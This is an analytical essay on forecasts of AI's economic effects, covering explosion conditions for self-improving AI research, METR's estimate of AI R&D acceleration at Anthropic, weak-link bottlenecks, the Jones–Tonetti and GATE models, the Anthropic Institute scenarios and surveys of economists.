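The estimates in the first four rows differ on whether progress in self-improving software would speed up or slow down, and none of them describes the development of today's general AI models. They also count only efficiency gains, which let software achieve the same result with less computing. Counting the new abilities that research gives AI would lower β. The plausible range in the last row comes from work by Daniel Eth and Davidson and allows for limits on experiments, which raise β. Forethought puts the chance that the software loop alone would keep progress accelerating at about 50 percent. The chance rises to about 75 percent with automated chip design, and to about 90 percent with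 automated chip production as well. All three figures leave out regulation and other human limits.

The explosion condition is less sensitive to this uncertainty than the software loop on its own is. If βS is 2, the most pessimistic value in the range, full automation of software research contributes only 0.5 to the total. For growth to explode, AI would then have to do 7.7 percent of the work in the other sectors instead of a negligible amount. That is still a small share, so the returns to software research probably affect the timing of an explosion more than whether one happens.

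### Computers for experiments

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to run on. If the number of computers is fixed, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers but does not directly give them more computers for experiments. If labour and experiments each contribute half of research input, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, doubling the researchers raises research input by only 41 percent. With a βS of 1, the software loop would otherwise be exactly at the threshold for an explosion, but this limit on experiments would reduce it to half that threshold.

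More efficient software may ease this limit, because the same computers can then run more experiments. But the limit is much tighter if the elasticity is below 1. At 0.5, again with equal weights, even an infinite number of researchers could at most double the pace of research on a given stock of computers. Little direct evidence on the elasticity exists, because AI companies have usually expanded staff and computing power together.

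### How fast automation must advance

In the explosion condition, f stays constant only if the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the tasks that people still do increasingly limit research as AI workers multiply, and the effective value of f falls.

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5, AI does half of the tasks, and there are as many AI researchers as human ones. A 1 percent rise in the AI workforce then raises research input by half a percent. If the AI workforce grows a hundredfold while the list of automated tasks stays the same, a further 1 percent rise adds only 0.01 percent to research input. To keep the gain at half a percent, AI must by then do 91 percent of tasks, and 99 percent after another hundredfold increase. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks of this kind do not overturn their result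 if automation advances fast enough. In this example, as AI approaches full automation, the share of tasks left to people must shrink about half as fast as the AI workforce grows. An AI workforce that grew tenfold every year would have to take over about two thirds of the remaining tasks each year, including any that prove to be bottlenecks.

### Why the Anthropic Institute model finds such a small effect

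*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In all three of its scenarios for the years to 2030, faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity. Anton Korinek co-wrote both papers, whose results differ because they model research differently.

In the Anthropic Institute model, AI does not change the share of GDP that goes to research, so it speeds up research only to the extent that it raises GDP. In the most extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, so research input is also 32 percent higher. If ideas would otherwise grow at 1 percent a year, they now grow at about 1.3 percent. In Davidson and colleagues' condition, the number of AI researchers instead rises with every improvement in chips and software, so it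 can grow much faster than GDP.

The Anthropic Institute model also has a single stock of ideas, with β at 2.86, in line with Bloom and co-authors' findings for the whole economy. Because it has no separate software and hardware sectors, where ideas are easier to find, the condition of Davidson and colleagues reduces to fY + fA/((1−α)βA). Even if AI did half of all work in both production and research, this sum would be only about 0.74.

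The short horizon makes the effect smaller still. At a β of 2.86, research input that stayed 32 percent higher would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent. But with ideas growing at around 1 percent a year, half of that gain would take about 22 years. By 2030 the stock would be only 0.6 percent higher than without AI.

Research in this model has no effect on what AI can do. Each scenario sets in advance how capable AI will become, so any gains from AI improving itself are already part of the assumptions. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their estimate of the innovation effect as "likely a lower bound". The model is therefore good evidence that a richer economy's larger research budget will matter little by 2030, but almost no evidence about whether AI can speed up its own development.

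### How much faster AI research has become

The most detailed evidence on that question comes from one company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. Its main measure was an index combining many tests of AI models' abilities. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that scores on this index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year from then on, a 1.9-fold speed-up (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

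The estimate depends on how METR analyses the tests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the tests have clear right answers, unlike many real tasks. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the change, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check either judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions.

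*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, concludes that AI is now speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Attributing to AI 80 percent of the total increase, which is 0.9 times the historical rate, gives a similar figure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from the group's model put the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 below 4 percent.

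To double the overall pace of AI progress, AI must make researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes partly from growth in training compute, which has not sped up, so a doubling requires software to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before. If researchers' labour and experimental computing matter equally, that takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises her rough estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

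Earlier estimates were far lower. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project cited an April survey in which Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at 4 times on average, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 times. A METR study of programmers had found gains of 4 to 20 percent, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Better models probably explain some of the difference. Self-reports may also be too optimistic, and Cotra's calculation cannot confirm them independently of METR's estimate because it starts from that estimate.

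If AI really is making software improve 2 to 3 times as fast, experiments limit progress less than some sceptics feared. At an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, extra labour could have sped up progress by at most 2 times, though the lower end of METR's range is consistent with that ceiling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR as finding no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. A year of data from one company is a short record for judging bottlenecks or diminishing returns.

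A doubled pace of research also differs from an explosion, in which the pace keeps rising. In Jones's equation, whatever the value of β, keeping software progress at twice its old rate requires research input to grow twice as fast as before. If human hiring and computer purchases continued at their old pace, AI's contribution would have to keep growing to sustain the doubled rate. If progress fell back towards its old rate, that would suggest AI had given research a one-time boost. Progress at three or four times the old rate, without faster growth in computing power, would be much stronger evidence that the feedback loop was sustaining itself.

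## Bottlenecks that could hold growth down

Faster AI research raises economic growth only as quickly as the rest of the economy can use the results. Many economists expect putting them to use to take decades, because producing almost anything requires many different tasks, and AI will take over some of them much later than others.

### Weak links

A weak link is an essential task that improves slowly and limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development builds on this idea. It is named after the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

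Weak links exist whenever the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. At σ = 0.5 the formula for output takes a simple form:

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Yₙ,

where Y is total output and Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task that the economy performs in a year. Each term on the right behaves like the time that one step takes when the steps follow one another. Speeding up a step shortens the total, but never by more than the time that step was taking. As Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, point out, if every task but one became infinitely productive, output would equal the amount of the one task left.

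### What a free task adds

Suppose a share s of all spending goes on one task, and AI makes that task free. At σ = 0.5, the task's term in the formula is a fraction s of the total. Removing it shrinks the total to 1 − s of its old size, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s).

This assumes that everything else stays the same, so the people who used to do the task now do nothing. If they instead move to the remaining tasks, and labour is the only input, each of those tasks gets 1/(1−s) times as many workers and output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s)².

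| Share of spending on the tasks that become free | Output if the freed workers stay idle | Output if they move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 10% | 1.11 times | 1.23 times |
| 33% | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times |

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so Jones tells audiences that infinite software would make the country only 2 percent richer. In the table, the gain would be about 4 percent if the programmers found other work. The arithmetic is right for what software does today. But an AI system that drafts contracts or answers customers takes over tasks counted as labour in the statistics, so the relevant share of GDP is much larger.

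Jones and Tonetti also consider free cognitive work, which they put at half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, output rises by only 18 percent. The formula gives 19 percent, which is the figure in Jones's published article, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). This again assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into manual work and doubled the labour available there, the gain would be 48 percent. Accountants can't quickly become electricians, so the lower figure is the better guide to the first few years and the higher one to later decades.

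### Where the spending goes

The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that an economy spends a growing share of its money on whatever improves slowly. When σ is below 1, the share spent on a fast-improving good shrinks, as happened with food, so that good's rapid growth adds less to overall growth.

Bottlenecks can slow growth quickly. Suppose industries run by AI start with half of all spending and keep growing 30 percent a year, while everything else grows 2 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is 0.5, the whole economy grows 16 percent a year at first, about 8 percent after five years, about 4 percent after ten, and just over 2 percent after twenty.

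Computers have followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income earned by information technology rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. This is good evidence that σ was below 1 for the tasks computers could do, but weaker evidence about AI, because older computers could do only what a programmer had spelled out, and cheaper computing did little to expand the range of tasks they could do.

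Acemoglu's low forecast rests partly on the same mechanism. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* explains that he assumes only about 5 percent of output is exposed to AI, because AI struggles where success is hard to verify, as in diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers. Workers whose tasks AI takes over move into health care, education and skilled trades, and average productivity barely rises.

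### Automation since 1950

How much past growth came from automation? In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms do each task with machines or with people, whichever costs less. The switch from people to machines adds nothing by itself, because firms make it at the moment when both methods cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machines go on improving faster than people would have. This gives

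TFP growth = baseline + capital share × machines' lead.

The baseline is the improvement in people's productivity at given tasks plus any general gain in efficiency. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year.

In American private business between 1950 and 2023, TFP grew 1.2 percent a year and capital earned an average of 35 percent of income. Jones and Tonetti put the baseline at −0.1 percent or lower and the machines' lead at 3.6 points or higher. Better machines therefore account for essentially all of the TFP growth.

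They then asked what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast, but firms had never used them for any task that people still did in 1950. TFP growth would have been at least 87 percent lower, because people's slow progress at those tasks would have limited it. Capital's share of income in 2023 would have been close to zero instead of 42 percent, because the tasks already automated by 1950 would have become so cheap.

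No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. It listed at least 100 essential tasks for a sector, all of which people could in principle perform, and estimated from published sources how far firms had automated each one at ten-year intervals. For private business, the average level of automation rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. On these figures, firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti also had to assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They justify this by Moravec's paradox, the observation that work that is hard for people, such as inverting matrices, is often easy for machines.

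The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, which Jones and Tonetti, in their January draft, called the key "weak link." If the true automation rate were half as high as estimated, the machines' lead would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1 and the baseline would explain nearly all of the growth. The choice of elasticity (σ) matters less. With σ at 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 would still have eliminated at least 57 percent of TFP growth.

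### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti simulate the future of an economy that spends part of its output on research. New ideas improve the machines, better machines take over more tasks, and higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, machines continue to improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have historically. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which is 9.5 points a year faster than people.

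If historical patterns continue, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. If the whole economy behaves like computing, growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. American growth since 2020 has been well below that path, so even if the mechanism is right, the predicted date for infinite growth is probably too early.

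In the slow simulation, GDP looks the same for about 75 years whether or not machines eventually take over every task. If they do, growth explodes. If 3 percent of tasks stay with people for good, growth ends up at the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

A single number, Φ, governs the middle case, in which the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never gets there. It plays the same part as the total in Davidson and colleagues' explosion condition. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, and otherwise settles at

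Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ).

The simulation based on computing has a Φ of 2.06. If Φ instead follows historical patterns, it is 0.95, and with population growing 1 percent a year, growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year. The eventual rate would be 9 percent if Φ were 0.90 and 32 percent if it were 0.97. Because small differences in Φ change the eventual growth rate so much, the model is much more informative about the next few decades than about that rate.

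Jones and Tonetti label their drafts preliminary, and several numbers have moved. The last column comes from slides that Jones presented in May.

| | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, across sectors | at least 5 points | at least 3 points | – |
| TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | essentially all | at least 87% | – |
| Income above trend in 2040, historical patterns | 4% | 3% | 4% |
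| Income above trend in 2060, historical patterns | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Growth in 2040, economy like computing | – | 9.6% | 13% |

*Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a February talk, attributes only "around half" of past growth to automation. Every revision still shows a slow start on historical patterns. The fast path has changed much more. The latest version puts income at about 3.2 times its 2020 trend by 2040, compared with 2.4 times in the March version.

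### The replies

Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that the two groups still disagree widely even when they are paid to find common ground, and suggests that they start from different beliefs about the world. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't persuade people who think AI has changed the rules, because a growth economist would have recognised every part of it ten years ago.

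Coey, responding to the January draft, suggests several changes to the model. Firms could aim research at the tasks that hold output back, since those tasks earn the highest returns. Ideas about AI could accumulate separately from other ideas, which would allow AI to improve itself. AI might change the productivity of research, a form of the Lucas critique. Machines could make people better at bottleneck tasks without replacing them. The model could also include a stock of digital workers that grows with investment.

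The last change would probably matter most, because growth in the model is slow only while output depends on human labour. By contrast, the incentive to attack bottlenecks has existed for as long as industry has, so the historical automation rate already partly reflects it. Coey has not built these extensions, and he concedes that building them is far harder than suggesting them.

Epoch AI built a model called GATE and concluded from it that Baumol effects are overrated. Growth in GATE can pass 20 percent a year with only 30 percent of tasks automated. Epoch AI then added investors who doubt that full automation is possible, AI companies that capture little of the value they create, and workers who never change tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent a year once AI had automated 40 percent of tasks.

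Part of the gap between the two models comes from σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. GATE's default corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti use. With other inputs fixed, making a third of the economy free raises output by 84 percent when σ is 0.6, but by only 19 percent when it is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti have better evidence for their value. They cite estimates between 0.3 and 0.7 for substitution between capital and labour, and argue that substitution between tasks must be harder, because those estimates include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines. But Epoch AI reports that very fast growth usually still occurs in GATE even with much tighter bottlenecks.

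GATE also makes some predictions that are hard to believe. Its default run has the world economy growing 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch AI itself calls extremely unlikely. It also implies that the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion. Investors may have been too cautious, but the gap between that figure and actual investment is large enough to suggest that the model is missing something.

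A simpler reply is that weak links disappear once machines can do every task. Jones and Tonetti agree, and growth explodes in their own fast simulation for this reason. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links are not human labour. It predicts that robots will match a typical person at general work by about 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The logic is sound, although energy or materials could then become the weak link. The 2030 date is much more speculative, since it depends on AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests carrying over to physical work.

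### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is under way, and that it can produce an explosion in GDP in a textbook growth model. They still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because five assumptions "need to all hold". AI must automate work quickly across the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes. There must be buyers for the extra output and firms willing to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much economic value. Finally, AI must automate research so thoroughly that technology grows explosively.

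Fast automation across the whole economy has the least support in current data. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that adoption is rising quickly, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and its effect on national productivity appears small so far. The Chinese journalist 高 (2026), in *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？*, describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of their firms used AI, yet more than 80 percent of the executives had seen no measurable effect on jobs or productivity in three years. The executives used AI tools for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Most of those three years came before AI agents that can work for hours unsupervised, so the survey is better evidence of how slowly firms reorganise than of what the technology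 can now do.

Slow adoption lowers growth even if the eventual gain is large. A technology that doubles output adds 7.2 percentage points a year to growth if it spreads in ten years, but only 2.3 points if it takes thirty. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Jones, for example, dates the start of self-driving cars to a 2005 robot race held by DARPA, the American defence research agency, and more than twenty years later the cars still have not replaced most human drivers.

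Regulation can turn a task into a weak link even when machines could do it. If the law kept AI out of industries with 20 percent of spending and everything else became free, output at σ = 0.5 could rise at most fivefold with other inputs fixed. That would limit growth severely over a century but much less over a decade, since a fivefold rise in ten years would mean growth of 17 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine objections to explosive growth, among them regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and conclude that none decisively rules it out. An obstacle can still make explosive growth unlikely without making it impossible.

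Spending can move away from automated goods for reasons other than price. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, goods that people value because another person provides them, and scarce physical inputs. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) reports on a book by three economists who expect the messiest jobs, rather than the hardest, to survive AI. If automated goods grow 30 percent a year and everything else grows 2 percent, overall growth stays above 10 percent only while at least 29 percent of spending goes to automated goods. In the earlier example, their share falls below that level within four years. The assumption can still hold if AI keeps moving into new industries, so it depends on the speed of automation.

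An old worry is that automation will leave too little demand. Ghosts of Electricity's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that a mass-market economy must decline once machines take most jobs, because workers are also the customers. But output creates an equal amount of income for somebody. If that income goes to the owners of machines, demand falls short only if they neither spend it nor find anything to invest in. A sudden shift of income could cause a recession while spending adjusts, but over a longer period investment is the more serious constraint.

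AI investment has been rising. The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites forecasts that this would roughly double in 2026. Even the doubled figure is under 3 percent of American GDP, whereas the economy in Korinek and Suh's model grows 18 percent a year by investing more than half of its output.

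Destructive incidents matter more in an economy with weak links. Jones warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward the harms, since an attacker needs to break only one of them. Under the formula at the start of this section, if a task takes 2 percent of spending, making it free raises output by 2 percent, but cutting its supply by 90 percent lowers output by 15 percent. A single loss of that size in a decade of 10 percent growth would still leave average growth above 8 percent a year. To keep growth in single digits, attacks would have to be repeated, or frightening enough to stop firms from using AI.

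The evidence from Anthropic in the previous section indicates that AI has begun to automate research, though it is too early to say whether the speed-up will sustain itself. But double-digit growth doesn't strictly require explosive technology, because if machines replaced all labour, enough saving could produce it without technical progress. Moll and Imas are therefore too strict when they require all five assumptions to hold.

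The assumptions also tend to hold or fail together, because AI capable of doing nearly every job would probably also do research, attract investment and leave few goods that only people could make. This makes them more likely to all hold than if they were independent. Five independent conditions with a 60 percent chance each would all hold only 8 percent of the time. Whether the assumptions hold depends mostly on how much work AI can do and how soon firms will let it.

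### The tasks that remain

AI can already do some of the work that once looked like a lasting bottleneck. Jones points out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, by now an old model, outperformed every human candidate on the company's two-hour coding exam. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem, open since 1991, about how sharply waves can focus. Until recently, proving a new theorem was a standard example of work that needed human insight.

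Jones points to a different human task in research, deciding which hypothesis to test. The proof doesn't refute this point, because mathematicians had chosen the problem decades earlier. But choosing questions takes little of most researchers' time, and it will limit progress only if people can't do it quickly or well enough to keep the machines busy.

Automating one part of a job can also leave the rest to people. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because he expected machines to read scans better soon. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Jones explains that reading scans is only part of their work, so faster reading can make the rest more valuable. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, whose whole job is a task that machines can take over.

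Physical work remains the largest gap in what AI can do. Jones and Tonetti list jobs that people are likely to keep for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and argues that the main limit on robots is now ordinary hardware engineering.

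How much this gap matters depends on σ. Suppose AI makes all cognitive work free over ten years, the displaced workers move into manual jobs, and everything else improves at its usual 2 percent a year. At Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, growth averages about 6 percent a year. At Epoch AI's 0.6, it averages about 12 percent, even without robots or extra investment in machines.

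## Forecasts from models, surveys and bets

The same AI could raise economic growth to 6 percent a year or to 12 percent, depending on the value of a single elasticity that nobody has measured well. Given such uncertainty, some forecasters multiply a few rough estimates together, some simulate a whole economy, some ask experts, and a few bet their own money.

### Counting tasks

The simplest method adds up the money that AI would save. If a task takes 2 percent of all spending and AI cuts its cost by 10 percent, the economy can make the same output with 0.2 percent fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.2 percent. Economists call this rule Hulten's theorem. Summed over all the tasks that AI affects, it gives

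TFP gain = share of output in tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where AI is profitable × saving on labour costs × labour's share of costs.

Daron Acemoglu used this formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used it the same year in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* Their answers differ tenfold. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets their inputs side by side:

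| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Acemoglu's first two inputs multiply to 4.6 percent, the "about 5 percent of output" cited in the previous section. His figure of 0.12 percent a year in the opening section is presumably for output, which rises by more than TFP because a more productive economy also builds more capital.

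The gap comes from three inputs. Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure is 3 times as high as Acemoglu's, their share of profitable tasks is 2.2 times as high and their cost saving is 1.5 times as high. Each difference looks like ordinary disagreement about a hard question, but multiplied together they make Aghion and Bunel's estimate about ten times as high as Acemoglu's. Replacing only Acemoglu's exposure figure with theirs would raise his estimate to 0.2 points a year.

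Both estimates describe the AI of 2024. According to Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Aghion and Bunel relied on ratings of the tasks that GPT-4 could do with added software. Acemoglu judged many exposed tasks to be of low value or not yet reliably automatable. AI agents that finish long jobs on their own would raise at least the first two inputs of the formula. The low forecast is therefore out of date, though the formula still works with new numbers.

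Because the formula uses a fixed list of tasks, it gives only a one-time rise in the level of output and leaves out any effect of AI on research.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues build the same formula into a model of the American economy up to 2030. They divide each task into instances, such as a single contract review, because firms may use AI for some reviews and not for others. In the model, AI affects only cognitive jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers, and people who lose those jobs take time to find work elsewhere. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

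In the middle scenario, called "substantial", AI can affect 30 percent of tasks by the start of 2030, and people use it for 40 percent of the instances of those tasks. Where they use it, the cost falls by 0.45 in logarithms, or about 36 percent. Labour earns 60 percent of income, so the rise in TFP is roughly

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2 percent.

The full model gives 3.1 percent. In the extreme scenario it gives 13.4 percent, lower than the simple product's 14.4 percent, because people spend a smaller share of their money on tasks that become very cheap.

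| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
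| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and people used it in about 10 percent of the instances of those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all work. To reach 30 percent by 2030, the share would have to double about every nine or ten months. Most of the increase comes late, with the share rising from about 17 to 30 percent in the last year alone. Growth of 15 percent therefore reflects how quickly work shifts to AI. In this model AI can never do more than 62 percent of all work, so growth would slow as AI's share approached that limit.

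GDP rises much more than TFP because work done by AI needs computers and other capital. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. This may be the least plausible part of the scenario. The model starts with capital worth 3.5 years of GDP, so the extra capital is worth nearly two years of GDP. Building it in three and a half years would take about half of GDP every year on top of normal investment. Even the substantial scenario would need extra investment of about 14 percent of GDP a year.

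Korinek and colleagues do not model saving. In all three scenarios, they assume that the capital stock grows 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what capital earns, and they acknowledge that saving at historical rates would provide less than this over five years. Whether the average worker gains depends on this assumption. If capital grew only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent above the no-AI path instead of 32 percent, and the average wage would be 9 percent below it instead of 10 percent above. If investors supplied any amount of capital at today's return, GDP would be 43 percent above the no-AI path and the average wage 30 percent above.

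They list many other omissions. The model has no catastrophes, politics, business cycles or financial crises, and job losses cannot reduce demand. It treats all workers within a group as alike and does not separate computing power from other capital. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes further objections from some of the economists who reviewed the draft. Some doubted that jobs exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme case was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case understates what the data already show. More than one thought the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress.

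Korinek and colleagues give the three scenarios no probabilities and say that none can be ruled out today. The paper is most useful for turning a view on what AI will do by 2030, and how widely firms will use it, into an estimate of the effect on GDP.

### The same question in GATE

Epoch AI's GATE model and the Anthropic Institute's model forecast fairly similar growth for a given amount of automation, although GATE's forecasts seem far more optimistic overall. When AI does 30 percent of the work, growth can exceed 20 percent a year in GATE and is 15 percent in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario.

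The models differ more in how AI advances. Korinek and colleagues choose the path of AI in advance. In GATE, investors decide how much to spend on computing power, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. This loop can run very fast if investors spend aggressively enough, which is why GATE's figure for the best level of AI investment is implausibly high. GATE also covers physical work and runs for decades, so AI can eventually automate all work. The choice between the models depends mostly on how quickly capital can flow into AI, which both probably overestimate.

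### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Fewer than one in thirty of the experts they contacted joined the sample. Younger and European economists were overrepresented, so they reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent.

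Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

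An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent probability, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The 39 percent now looks too high, because by the end of 2026 AI agents could already do much of what the slow scenario describes for software.

The next table gives each group's median forecast of yearly US GDP growth.

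| | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The overall forecasts are a little above the roughly 2 percent that most official and private forecasters expect for the late 2020s. The forecasts for rapid progress, at around 4 percent, are close to American growth between 1951 and 1973. No group's median is close to 30 percent. But the economists were much less certain in the rapid scenario, where their typical range for the late 2040s ran from 1 to 7 percent.

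### Disagreement about AI and about its effects

Economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about how much a given level of AI will affect growth. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that disagreement about AI's capabilities was the main reason. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the total spread of the economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 into parts. About 84 percent was each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16 percent was disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario, and only 0.3 percent was disagreement about how likely the scenarios were, so by this measure the economists disagreed far more about AI's effects than about its capabilities.

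This result depends on the economists' expectation that growth would be similar under moderate and rapid progress. They did disagree about capabilities. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. This hardly affected their growth forecasts because their median forecast was 2.6 percent under moderate progress and 3.3 percent under rapid progress. Moving 13 percentage points of probability from moderate to rapid progress therefore raises expected growth by only 0.1 percentage points. If rapid progress meant growth of 30 percent, the same shift would raise it by 3.6 points.

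Among people who think even very capable AI will change growth only modestly, differing views about capabilities have little effect on growth forecasts. These people could disagree widely with someone who expects explosive growth, both about how capable AI will become and about how much a given level of capability would raise growth. The scenarios are also broad, as Karger and colleagues point out, so two people who both accept "rapid" progress may have different AI capabilities in mind, and some of their apparent disagreement about economics may be about AI.

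### Sound judgement or anchoring

In the rapid scenario, machines outperform people at most work at no greater cost, and the median economist thinks this would add about 1 percentage point to growth. Either the economists know something about how slowly economies change, or they anchored on the historical growth rate, starting from it and adjusting too little.

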